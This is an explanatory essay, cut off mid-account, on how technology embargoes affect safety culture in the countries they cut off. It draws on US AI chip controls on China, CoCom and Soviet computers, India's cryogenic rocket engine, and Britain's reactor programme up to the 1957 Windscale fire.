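# Technology embargoes and safety culture in the countries they cut off

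## How could an embargo change the safety of a technology?

A technology embargo is a state's refusal to let another country have a technology. The United States has had one against China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of chipmaking machines and of the advanced chips used to train AI models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces the policy from earlier measures against single firms to further rounds of controls in 2023 and 2024. People disagree about how the policy affects the safety of AI.

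Supporters say that the controls give developers time to work on safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, in 2025 that if American and Chinese developers are level, neither side can slow down without falling behind. With a two-year lead, he said, the Americans could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. He conceded that the attempt might be futile. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made the same argument with a lead of 12 to 24 months, and added that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

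Critics say that the controls are producing a second AI industry, which has its own norms and is harder for foreigners to observe. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that denial pushed China into building a cheaper and self-sufficient set of chips, software and models. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consultancy, writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that American rules forced firms to pull their staff out of Chinese chip factories, so the companies that knew those factories best now know much less about them. Triolo had argued in 2025, in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that the controls also block any worldwide agreement on AI safety, since no such agreement can work without China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding was not convinced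 by the supporters' premise that a large American lead makes outcomes safer.

Both sides could be right. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that the controls buy time and also that a technologically autonomous China poses a greater risk of strategic surprise. He reconciles these points by saying that China would have sought autonomy anyway. Supporters also focus mostly on what American developers would do with a lead, while critics focus on what happens inside China and who can find out about it.

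The debate over technology controls predates AI. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, on a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, describes Cold War controls that aimed at "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union. According to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, the standard reply to "hawks" is that strict controls encourage rivals to develop technologies that may end up better than the original. The hawks' target was once the Soviet Union and is now China. Past cases to study range from British reactors after 1946 to South Korean internet banking.

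### What the terms mean

An embargo can cover knowledge and services as well as goods. Governments usually carry it out through licensing rules called export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, quotes a 1976 American report that described technology as "specific know-how", the knowledge a manufacturer needs to design and make a product. Some of that know-how is tacit, which means it is unwritten and people pass it on by working together. In 2025 American officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop engineers from Tokyo Electron and ASML from maintaining their companies' chipmaking machines in Chinese plants.

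A technology lineage is a line of designs, tools and trained people in which each generation builds on the last. A country can join a foreign seller's lineage by buying a reactor, sending its operators to train with the seller and receiving the seller's later corrections, but an embargo can cut the country off from that lineage.

Safety culture is the set of habits and institutions that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with output, speed or prestige. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the term in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident, and expanded on it in 1988. Other writers took it up before anyone had settled what it meant or how to assess it, so the group wrote a definition, published in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in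 organizations and individuals" that gives safety issues at nuclear plants, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants. The group expected every operator to say that it already behaved like this, so it added signs that a visitor could check, such as whether bonuses depend on output alone and whether staff report errors that had no consequences. By 2016 the agency had widened its wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, and ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces this version.

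Outside visibility is what foreigners can learn about a programme's designs, accidents, tests and capabilities. It is separate from safety, since secret and open programmes can each be careful or reckless. But foreigners cannot warn of a fault or learn from it if they don't know about it.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute controls are export controls on AI chips, the machines that make them, and remote rental of the chips. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says only a handful of developers work at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically using large numbers of advanced chips. An embargo on AI looks feasible because these developers depend on chips, which are physical and scarce.

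### How an embargo could do harm

Though not about embargoes, the IAEA's 1991 document describes what a safe nuclear organisation relies on, and much of this can come from abroad.

An embargo can make a technology less safe by cutting off parts and tools. An operator who cannot replace a failed sensor has to shut the plant, run without the sensor or improvise a substitute. The IAEA treats the backlog of maintenance work and the time that safety systems are out of action as indicators of how seriously an operator takes safety. Under an embargo, both can worsen even if the staff are as conscientious as before. An embargo can also cut off the simulators on which control-room staff practise and the software engineers use to analyse faults.

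Accident reports and operating experience may matter more. Serious faults are rare at any one plant, so a country with few plants learns slowly from its own. The IAEA expects managers to draw on all relevant experience, and research bodies to follow work worldwide that could change a safety analysis. It also expects governments to minimise "any commercial or political impediments" to safety exchanges. An embargo is such an impediment unless the government that imposes it exempts safety knowledge. That exemption is hard to define because the same knowledge often improves both safety and performance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a technique that would make an AI model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and suggests that a country should want even its adversaries to have it. The decision would be much harder if the two percentages were closer.

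An embargo also keeps foreign inspectors and the supplier's engineers away. The IAEA recommends bringing in experts from outside an organisation because they have seen how others do things. Foreign engineers have the further advantage that their careers do not depend on the ministry that ordered the plant.

An embargo can also add urgency. A government that has been refused a technology may treat building its own as a test of the nation and set a deadline for it. The IAEA wants safety to override production and project schedules where necessary, and wants enough experienced staff for people to work "without undue haste or pressure". A project manager with a national deadline will find both expectations hard to meet.

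An embargo makes the target more secretive, because it has motives to hide its progress from the state that imposed the embargo and has to hide its purchases. The Cipher Brief reports congressional testimony that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to get about two million chip components made in Taiwan. A buyer that hides its purchases cannot easily report a defect to the manufacturer or ask for a correction, because doing so would expose the purchase. Secrecy towards foreigners can also spread within the country, leaving a plant's operators without information that its designers have.

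### How an embargo could help

The arguments that an embargo could make a technology safer are mostly deductions, and they have had less attention. An embargo may slow a technology's growth, which gives regulators and operators more time to learn between generations, and it may also keep the technology small. A country with four reactors has fewer places where an accident could happen than a country with forty, and a developer with few chips may be unable to train the most dangerous models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes restricting the best chips so that nobody trains frontier systems in states where the work is more likely to be unsafe and insecure.

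An embargo can reduce the number of plants while making each one more dangerous. The expected number of accidents in a year is roughly the number of plants multiplied by the chance of an accident at each. If an embargo halves the number of plants and doubles the chance of an accident at each, the expected total stays the same. People who say that an embargo "made the technology less safe" may be referring to either the expected total or the chance at each plant.

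A third possible benefit is variety in design. When many countries run one supplier's design, a hidden flaw in it endangers all of them, and a country that develops its own design avoids that flaw. But its design will have other flaws, and fewer people will be looking for them. The IAEA attributes improvements in safety to a well-judged mixture of innovation and proven techniques, and a country that starts afresh gives up many of the proven techniques.

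### A starved copy, a clone or a different design

Writers on embargoes often say that the target "built its own". The phrase covers three situations with different consequences for safety.

The target country may keep running the foreign technology without the supplier's help. An example of such a "starved copy" would be a Chinese chip plant full of Dutch machines that Dutch engineers are no longer allowed to service. The design is as good as before, but there is danger from wear, missing parts and corrections the supplier no longer sends. Foreigners still understand the machines well, even if they don't know what condition they are in.

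A clone is a copy of a foreign design, built in the embargoed country's own factories. It has the original's faults and may add others, because a drawing shows the thickness of a pipe but not the failed test that led the designers to choose that thickness. Foreign accident reports still apply to a clone, but its makers may not be able to get them.

Foreign experience applies only partly to a truly different design, and foreigners can infer little about such a design from their own. The critics who fear a separate Chinese frontier are worried about this outcome, but evidence of starved copies or clones does not establish it. One country can also have starved copies, clones and truly different designs at once, in different layers of the same technology. Ding calls the idea of an all-Chinese or all-American AI system fanciful, and points out that Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers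 a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### Why causation is hard to show

Governments tend to embargo states that are secretive, hostile or in a hurry to build weapons, and many of these states have also been poor. Each of these conditions can make a technology dangerous even without an embargo. If such a state has an accident, the embargo and the accident may both result from the same policy.

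An embargo's effect on safety is hard to measure, partly because no one can observe the same country without the embargo. The same problem affects the simpler question of whether embargoes slow their targets' technological progress. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that Western controls on the Soviet Union probably mattered, but finds their effect hard to separate from the Soviet economy's weakness at absorbing and spreading technology, including the technology it did obtain. Safety is even harder to study because accidents are few and governments hide some of them.

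China's big industrial programmes for chips began years before the American controls, as Anthropic notes, so the controls cannot be the whole reason for its drive towards self-sufficiency. Its rules on recommendation algorithms date from 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls, so its AI regulation had already begun to develop in its own way. China has also chosen some of its isolation. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that when Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, in order to steer demand to domestic chips.

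### What to ask of each case

Three questions help to separate an embargo's effects from those of the state it was aimed at.

An explanation that blames an embargo for an accident should name something specific that the embargo withheld, such as a set of test results, a training course or a spare part. A general worsening of relations is too vague. The explanation should also show that the target country could not get what was withheld another way, because embargoed countries have obtained a good deal through spies, published papers and third countries.

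To blame an accident on knowledge that an embargo withheld, one has to show that the missing knowledge contributed to the failure. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* recounts that the plant's operating organisation had not learned of the reactor characteristics that made running at low power extremely hazardous. If Soviet designers knew of them, the barrier that mattered was inside the country. An embargo could still have contributed in such a case by encouraging secrecy, but that is a weaker claim and needs its own evidence.

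One way to judge an embargo's effect on safety is to look at what changed when contact resumed. If foreign engineers point out a hazard that the operators had missed, and the operators correct it, then isolation was probably making the technology less safe. If the operators already knew of the hazard but lacked the money or authority to deal with it, isolation explains less. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the historical record, but it is a rough one because contact tends to resume when much else is changing too, such as when a government falls, a war ends, or foreign money arrives with the advice. For AI chips, this comparison isn't fully possible yet because the main controls are still in force.

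## Did past embargoes slow their targets, and did the targets build something different?

The closest precedent for the controls on AI chips is the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. The United States and its allies ran it from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. American officials and spies spent years trying to work out how long it delayed Soviet technology. Soviet computers show what a large country with good engineers did when it could not freely buy the leading machines. India's attempt to make a rocket engine that it had hoped Russia would teach it to build is a much smaller case, with a different outcome.

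### CoCom and its lists

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study for the US Congress, records that Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia followed in the 1980s. The members signed no treaty and relied on each other's word. They met in Paris and made their decisions unanimously and in secret. In the early years American aid held the group together. In 1949 aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

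The committee kept separate lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list because it covered dual-use goods, such as jet engines and computers, which have both civilian and military uses. They agreed to ban sales of some of these goods, limit the quantities sold of others, and track who used the rest.

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. A sister committee applied stricter rules to China until 1957. When the fighting in Korea stopped, European governments that wanted to trade with the East pressed for a shorter list, and by July 1958 it was down to 118 items. In 1976 it had 149 items.

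These counts are a poor guide to how much the embargo covered, because a single entry for computers covers more products every year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a second expansion from the late 1970s that the counts don't show. American officials shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for making them, and the Defense Department listed critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington urged its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including common commercial ones.

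Members could also get around the controls legally by requesting one-off exceptions, which the group considered each week. The value of the approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States had the strictest national list but accounted for about half of the approved exceptions, probably because American firms led the world in computers and so had the most to sell.

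### How much delay did the embargo cause?

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own department's work, and his estimate does not show how much of that lead came from the controls. The economist Philip Hanson gave no figure in his 1981 book on Soviet trade and technology, but he concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it had helped to delay them.

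In April 1982, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave reasons to think that weak enforcement was shortening the delay. Its report, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), describes how Soviet and East European agents set up dummy companies in the West to buy chipmaking equipment, then reshipped it to hide its destination. In a little over ten years they obtained hundreds of machines, covering every stage of production from preparing silicon wafers to testing finished chips. The CIA estimated that this equipment, if combined, could meet all of the Soviet military's need for high-quality microelectronics, or half of the whole country's.

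The Defense Department later estimated the damage, using papers that a KGB insider, code-named Farewell, had passed to the West. It concluded that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If that is right, Soviet microelectronics covered about sixteen years of Western progress in ten. Stolen and smuggled equipment could hardly have helped that much unless the lack of it had been holding the Soviets back, so the estimate is also evidence that the embargo slowed them where they did not evade it.

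In the Farewell papers, Soviet officials also estimated that about 70 percent of the items they acquired in the West between 1976 and 1980 were under national security export controls, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*. The proportion was apparently much the same over the next five years, when Western controls were stricter. Nobody knows how many purchases the stricter rules prevented, so the steady proportion does not show that the controls failed.

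The official figures do not fit together well. Mountain's figure of two to five years in 1978 is hard to reconcile with a lead of ten years or more shortly before. A 1983 intelligence estimate, preserved in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet military systems generally about five years behind the West, but up to fifteen years behind the United States in some important areas of computing. Much depends on what an analyst counts, since a country may be three years behind in producing its first working chip but ten years behind in producing a million good ones.

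The CIA publicly released its 1982 report while the Reagan administration was campaigning for tighter controls, so officials also had a political motive to stress how much the Soviets had gained. In a secret 1985 assessment, *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up*, the agency was gloomier about Soviet prospects and expected the American lead in general-purpose computing to grow for the rest of the decade.

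The best-known breach of the embargo came to light in 1987. American analysts found that Soviet submarines had more sophisticated propellers than any the country had made before, making them quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the propellers to advanced milling machines that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Våpenfabrik had sold to a Leningrad shipyard's suppliers in violation of CoCom's rules. Toshiba had at first refused the Soviet buyers, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales as only "slightly above" the permitted limits.

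Five years before the discovery, the CIA had named submarine quieting as a field in which the Soviets lagged significantly and would look for Western technology. The Soviets had a world-class submarine industry and strong reasons to solve the problem, yet a few machine tools from abroad seem to have made a large difference. This is some of the best evidence that the embargo had been withholding technology that mattered. It also shows how easy such an embargo is to undo, since one member's lax enforcement gave a firm in another country a reason to cheat.

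### Did the Soviet Union lag because it absorbed technology badly?

*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet Union's technological lag more to its economy's poor absorption of technology than to CoCom. A new process could make factory managers miss their quotas, and they had no competitors to fear. By the time Soviet engineers had fully copied a Western plant, the West had newer technology.

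The CIA largely agreed in its secret assessment. It attributed the lag in computers to central planning, extreme secrecy between institutes, quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, poor coordination between designers and factories, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. It did not list Western export controls among the causes.

One Soviet purchase comes close to a test of the argument, because it included the technology, the machines and the manuals, and production still fell far short. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a kind of computer memory that keeps its contents when the power fails, along with enough documentation to build duplicate plants. The Japanese handed over the factory, in Yerevan, in December 1976. It was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its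 first eighteen months, less than 5 percent of its rated output for that period. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals and found no fault with the Japanese equipment.

Computers often worked poorly even after they reached their users. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, cites an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that kept an expensive new computer in a room without air conditioning. The computer broke down from overheating and ran three hours a day, against a norm of fifteen. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union.

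Poor absorption cannot be the whole explanation, because the lag in microelectronics shrank after the mid-1970s, when the supply of Western equipment increased, even though central planning remained. That explanation is strongest for technologies that have to spread through thousands of ordinary factories and offices, and weaker for the military, which had first call on skilled people and good materials and often needed only a few machines. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union legally bought American machines for grinding the tiny precision bearings used in missile guidance. The CIA judged that a few of these machines could have supplied every missile designer in the country. Without them, Soviet plants could probably have made bearings of the same quality on their own machines, but over a long period and with an abnormally high reject rate.

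That example suggests that the embargo could delay Soviet weapons by years, and cause a lot of waste, when they depended on a few machines that the Soviets could not make themselves. The embargo explains much less about why Soviet offices and factories made poor use of computers.

The two explanations also overlap. Goodman stresses that know-how moves best through personal contact, which an embargo discourages, so a country may absorb technology badly partly because it is under embargo. In computing, though, the Soviet government itself prevented much of this contact by restricting its specialists' travel abroad. It also kept information from spreading at home.

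### From native computers to copies of IBM's

Soviet computing started only slightly behind the West. In 1948 engineers began work on the MESM, a stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in its own memory. It was running in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC, the first such machine, and before any other in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to manufacture a computer in series. The designers knew Western work from published papers, and an early Soviet calculator followed an IBM model, but they designed the main machines themselves.

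The gap widened from the late 1950s, and the embargo seems to have had little to do with it. American companies discovered that they could sell computers to businesses for payrolls and records. Soviet officials still thought of computers as tools for scientific calculation, and the country had no business-machine industry whose salesmen might have persuaded them otherwise. The M-20, a machine for the military and high-priority factories, ran on vacuum tubes. By the time its transistor version appeared in late 1964, American manufacturers had given up vacuum-tube machines. Goodman believes that the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them. Another CIA paper found that Soviet scientists had devised computers almost as early as Western scientists had, and that the worst problems were in mass production and use.

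By the early 1960s Soviet organisations needed computers for record-keeping. They wanted a compatible family for this, a range of models that all run the same programs, so that a growing enterprise could move to a larger machine without rewriting its programs. The first Soviet attempt, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was designed domestically. It was hard to program and badly suited to handling records, and Goodman doubts that the factory ever made more than 1,000 of the machines. IBM launched a compatible family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

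The Soviet government announced a new family of computers in December 1967 and spent the next year trying to recruit its East European allies to help build it. The family was officially named the Unified System, but people called it Ryad, Russian for "series". The partners argued about whose design to use. National pride was a reason to choose one of their own, but the East Germans, who were already working on IBM-compatible machines, wanted the architecture of IBM's System/360. A machine's architecture includes the basic instructions that all its programs rely on.

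The East Germans won the argument in large part because of software. IBM and its customers had spent billions of dollars and tens of thousands of man-years writing programs, and a computer with the same instructions could run them. The West could not effectively withhold this software, because it was in thousands of offices around the world and several Soviet bloc countries had legally bought smaller System/360s with the programs included.

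Goodman calls the Ryads a "functional duplication" of IBM's machines. They had IBM's instructions and connections, so a programmer would have seen a clone, but they did not copy its detailed components or manufacturing techniques, and much of the engineering inside was native. Between 70 and 80 research and production enterprises took part, and the work took them as long as the original had taken IBM.

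The table compares the lag before and after the decision to copy.

| Western product | Soviet counterpart | Lag in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 (native) | 2 | Goodman |
| IBM 1400 series, 1960–61 | Ural-10 series, 1965 (native) | 4–5 | Goodman |
| IBM System/360 | Ryad-1 (copied architecture) | 7–8 | CIA |
| IBM System/370 | Ryad-2 (copied architecture) | 7–8 | CIA |
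| American 16-bit minicomputers | SM series (mostly copied) | 4–6 | CIA |
| Intel 8080A microprocessor | K580 (close copy) | 5 | CIA |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1976 | None before 1985 | At least 9 | CIA |

Copying did not close the gap. Both generations of Ryad arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they imitated, and the CIA estimated that ordinary users were about four years further behind after accounting for quantity, quality and value for money. A country that waits for a foreign product to succeed before copying it starts each generation several years behind.

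Native design would not necessarily have done better. The Ural-10 came out sooner after its American counterpart than the Ryads did after theirs, but it was a poor machine that few people could use. The Ryads came with disk storage, printers that could handle Cyrillic text and a huge supply of borrowed software. By the end of the 1970s, several thousand were in operation.

Soviet designers also continued to develop their own computers while copying foreign ones. Known production of the Ryads used only a fraction of Soviet computer-making capacity, and much of the rest went to secret military and scientific machines. Soviet designers built the Elbrus, a computer meant to link up to ten processors, and the M-10, another multiprocessor. Foreign influence was strong even here, since the organisation of the Elbrus resembled that of an American Burroughs computer. Copying went further in chips.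 One CIA paper called all Soviet monolithic integrated circuits copies of American designs, although the 1985 assessment found that at least one Soviet microprocessor showed native design ability.

The copies were also easier for foreigners to judge. The CIA could date a Soviet minicomputer by comparing it with the American original, and knew what software it would run. It had to rely on brochures, émigrés and remarks by Soviet scientists to learn about the Elbrus, a Soviet design, and could only estimate that between five and ten were made each year. If the Soviet Union had built its whole industry around its own designs, outsiders would probably have known much less about what it could do.

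The Soviets decided to copy IBM mainly because they wanted its software, not because of the embargo. RCA, an American company, had copied the System/360's architecture before they did, and Japanese companies did it more successfully than anyone. None of these companies was under an embargo, and they copied IBM to win some of its customers. The embargo may have made copying more attractive to the Soviets by making the originals harder to buy, but IBM's success was enough to attract imitators without one.

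### India's rocket engine

India's case involved far fewer people and a single product, the cryogenic rocket engine. This engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, stored at extremely low temperatures. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do, so it is valuable in the upper stage of a rocket that carries heavy satellites to high orbits. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space-export agency, for cryogenic stages and the technology to make them.

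The United States objected that the deal would breach the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on both organisations. Russia gave way in 1993 and withdrew the technology from the deal, but it still sold India seven finished stages. ISRO started its own engine project in 1994. The first flight of an Indian-made cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014.

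Just over twenty years passed between Russia's withdrawal and that success, but India would have needed some of those years to master the engine even with Russian help. An earlier engine, the Vikas, gives some idea of how many. It is an Indian-built version of the Viking, which burns propellants that are much easier to handle, and ISRO agreed with a French company in 1974 to obtain the technology. With the company's cooperation, engineers first tested the Vikas in 1985, eleven years after the agreement, and it first flew on a launcher in 1993, nineteen years after the agreement.

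If the 1991 contract had gone at the same pace, India would have tested a cryogenic engine in about 2002 and flown one in about 2010. By that estimate, the denial delayed India by about four years. The delay was as long as twelve years if a flight could have followed soon after the test, since the rest of the rocket was ready by 2001. This is a rough calculation from a single comparison, and some of the delay had domestic causes. In 1994, for instance, Indian police arrested the project's head, Nambi Narayanan, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false.

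The denial held back India's ability to make the engine much more than its ability to use one. The rocket flew with Russian stages from 2001, so the space programme was affected less than the engine's development.

The engine that flew in 2014 was Indian-made but only partly an independent design. It has similar thrust to the Russian KVD-1 that it replaced and also uses staged combustion, in which the gas that drives the engine's pumps goes on to burn in the main chamber. ISRO had designed the rocket around the Russian stage, so it had good reason to stay close to the Russian engine. Indian engineers departed further from the Russian design in their next engine, once they had experience and a new rocket to design for. That engine, the larger CE-20, first flew in 2017. It has more than two and a half times the thrust and uses a simpler cycle that discards the gas after it drives the pumps.

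### When does an embargoed country copy, and when does it diverge?

An embargo that leaks knowledge but blocks materials is more likely to produce a different design than one that leaks everything. If a country can get the product, the manuals and the software, as the Soviet Union could for IBM's computers, copying is cheaper and less risky than starting again. If it learns only that something is possible and roughly how it works, and lacks a material or machine that the original design requires, it may build something different. British engineers were in this position after 1946, when they had neither full American reactor data nor a supply of enriched uranium, and they turned to gas-cooled reactors.

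A country's own engineers make it possible to build something different, but having many of them does not guarantee it. The Soviet Union had far more computer engineers than India had specialists in cryogenic engines, and it still chose IBM's architecture for its main family of computers. Its managers wanted a proven design because a failure would have hurt them and copying was safe. A country with many engineers can also copy and develop its own designs at the same time, as the Soviets did when they copied for ordinary users and kept their own teams working on special machines. If a country has few engineers, it may have to copy first to train them.

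A large home market gives manufacturers practice. American chipmakers told the CIA that high volume quickly exposed the faults in their production processes, and the agency suspected that Soviet output of microprocessors was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller than the non-communist world's. India's rocket flew only seven times between 2001 and 2010, so after each failure the programme had to wait a long time before it could try a correction.

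A large market can also support software and accessories for a country's own standard. The Soviet Union had a large population, but a thousand or so Ural-10s were far too few to attract as much software as came with IBM's design. A new rocket engine has to fit a rocket, but it does not depend on outside programmers. This may be why India could change course within one generation of engines, while the Soviets were already planning a third generation of IBM-compatible machines in the 1980s.

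China is better placed to diverge than either country was. It has many engineers and a huge home market, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds its companies much better than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology. The chip controls will probably delay China less than CoCom delayed the Soviet Union, because much of CoCom's effect came from Soviet weakness in this area. Chinese supercomputers have already moved towards native processors under American restrictions. But the designers of Chinese AI chips, like the designers of the Ryads, are tempted to stay compatible with foreign hardware, because so much of the world's AI software was written for it.

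## What happened when Britain was cut off from American reactor knowledge?

Britain after 1946 is the clearest case for judging how an embargo affects safety, because it lacked most of the traits that make other embargoed countries hard to assess. It was a democracy and a US ally, and its scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project. In October 1957, a fire broke out in one of the two reactors it had built, largely without American help, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England.

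### What the McMahon Act took away

Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb in 1943, and the British expected the partnership to outlast the war. Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946 and which is commonly called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. The act put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the American programme and barred the release of "restricted data", a category that covered civilian reactors as well as bombs. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the penalty could be death. The bill had originally offered some scientific exchange. But while Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the section on "Dissemination of Information" became one on "Control of Information".

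The British had gaps in their knowledge of atomic energy. The physicist John Cockcroft had run the wartime atomic project in Canada, where his team designed a reactor, and William Penney had worked on the bomb. But Christopher Hinton, the engineer whom the government asked to design and build its plutonium factories, "knew nothing at all about atomic energy" at the time, according to *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme* (Gowing, 1974), a set of extracts from the British official history. The engineers who had built and run plutonium reactors were the Americans at Hanford, in Washington State.

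Roger Makins, a British diplomat, told the State Department in early 1947 that Britain could manage without American data, but that having it would save time, money and effort on problems the Americans had already solved. The conversation appears in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission.

In January 1948 Britain, the United States and Canada agreed on a partial exchange called the modus vivendi. Britain gave up its wartime right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, and its share of Congolese uranium for two years. In return, the Americans would discuss nine areas, including health and safety, the design of some power reactors, and the basic properties of reactor materials. One of the commissioners, Lewis Strauss, worried about sharing even health and safety information, because it would also help a country defend itself against radiological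 weapons.

The arrangement worked for about half a year. The commission approved the exchange on reactor materials on 8 July 1948, with Strauss dissenting. Five weeks later he learned that an American metallurgist on his way to Britain had permission to discuss plutonium metallurgy, which is useful for making bombs. Two senators protested to the defence secretary, and *Atomic Shield* describes the programme afterwards as "almost in shambles". American officials tried to negotiate a fuller partnership in 1949, but the talks ended in February 1950 when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, was exposed as a Soviet spy.

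Britain was never completely isolated, because Canada kept helping. British chemists worked at Canada's Chalk River laboratory on a process for separating plutonium from used fuel, and Britain used Canadian plutonium to practise making the metal before Windscale could supply any. But the Canadian reactor used heavy water to slow its neutrons, while Britain had chosen graphite, and it was the United States that had long experience of running large graphite reactors.

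### Why Britain chose air cooling

The Windscale reactors, then called "piles", were huge stacks of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel. The graphite was the moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Workers pushed aluminium-cased fuel cartridges in at the front, and used cartridges fell out at the back into water. About two tons of air a second blew through each pile and straight out of a chimney some 400 feet high.

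Hanford's reactors also used graphite, but river water cooled them. The British rejected this design on safety grounds, according to *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025). If the water stopped flowing, people might have to leave a wide area around the reactor, and Britain had no site with enough empty land. Air cooling avoided that accident, but in a core fire the air would supply oxygen to the flames and could carry radioactive material into the countryside.

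In the spring of 1948 three Americans visited Harwell under the modus vivendi. One of them, Walter Zinn, who directed the main American reactor laboratory, asked why the British did not copy the proven, water-cooled Hanford design. Cockcroft gave him the technical reasons. The British therefore knew about the alternative when they chose air cooling. Their choice also had an American precedent, an air-cooled graphite reactor built at Oak Ridge during the war.

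### Wigner energy

A fast neutron can knock a carbon atom in graphite out of its place. That atom knocks out others, about two thousand by an estimate that the physicist Eugene Wigner made in Chicago in December 1942. The displaced atoms lodge elsewhere in the crystal and leave gaps behind, so the graphite swells. It also stores energy, called Wigner energy. In cool graphite the displaced atoms stay where they are and the energy accumulates. If the graphite gets hot enough, some of them drop back into the gaps and give off heat, which frees others nearby.

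Operators can release the energy stored in graphite by deliberately heating it, a process called annealing. At Windscale they shut the pile down, then ran the nuclear reaction at low power with little cooling until part of the graphite began to release its energy. Normally the release then spread through the core, and temperatures rose, levelled off and fell. Some areas could overheat, however, while others released no energy.

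By early 1946 the graphite in the American reactors at Hanford had swollen enough to bend the tubes that held the fuel, and in March the army shut down the oldest reactor to preserve it. Some engineers expected the others to last only two to five years. In 1947 researchers at General Electric, which then ran Hanford, found that they could reverse the swelling by running the reactors at about 300°C and cooling them slowly. This was a year after the McMahon Act and three years before the first Windscale pile started up.

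It is uncertain how much of this reached Britain. Charles Wende, a General Electric engineer from Hanford, was with Zinn at Harwell and could have explained the problem. But the commission had not yet approved the exchange on reactor materials, which covered moderators, and the programme collapsed soon after the approval. Wende or others may have given informal warnings. Hanford's engineers knew about annealing before either Windscale pile ran. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes it as still a "novel and little-understood" operation in 1957, in a pile "built before it was known". That may be true of Britain.

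Hanford's experience would also have been only a partial guide for the British, who had to heat graphite in a pile full of air. Hanford's engineers worried mainly about the graphite swelling, and they kept it in helium, partly so that it could not burn.

### The fire

By October 1957 the staff at Windscale had annealed their graphite seven times. Their written instructions for this difficult operation were a memo of fewer than a hundred words. The pile also had too few instruments to show them what was happening throughout the core during an anneal.

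The operators began the eighth anneal on 7 October. The pile heated up, but the energy release seemed to be dying away before it had spread through all the graphite. On the morning of 8 October they applied nuclear heat again. Penney's official inquiry found that parts of the pile were still getting hotter then, and that the second heating came "too soon and too rapidly".

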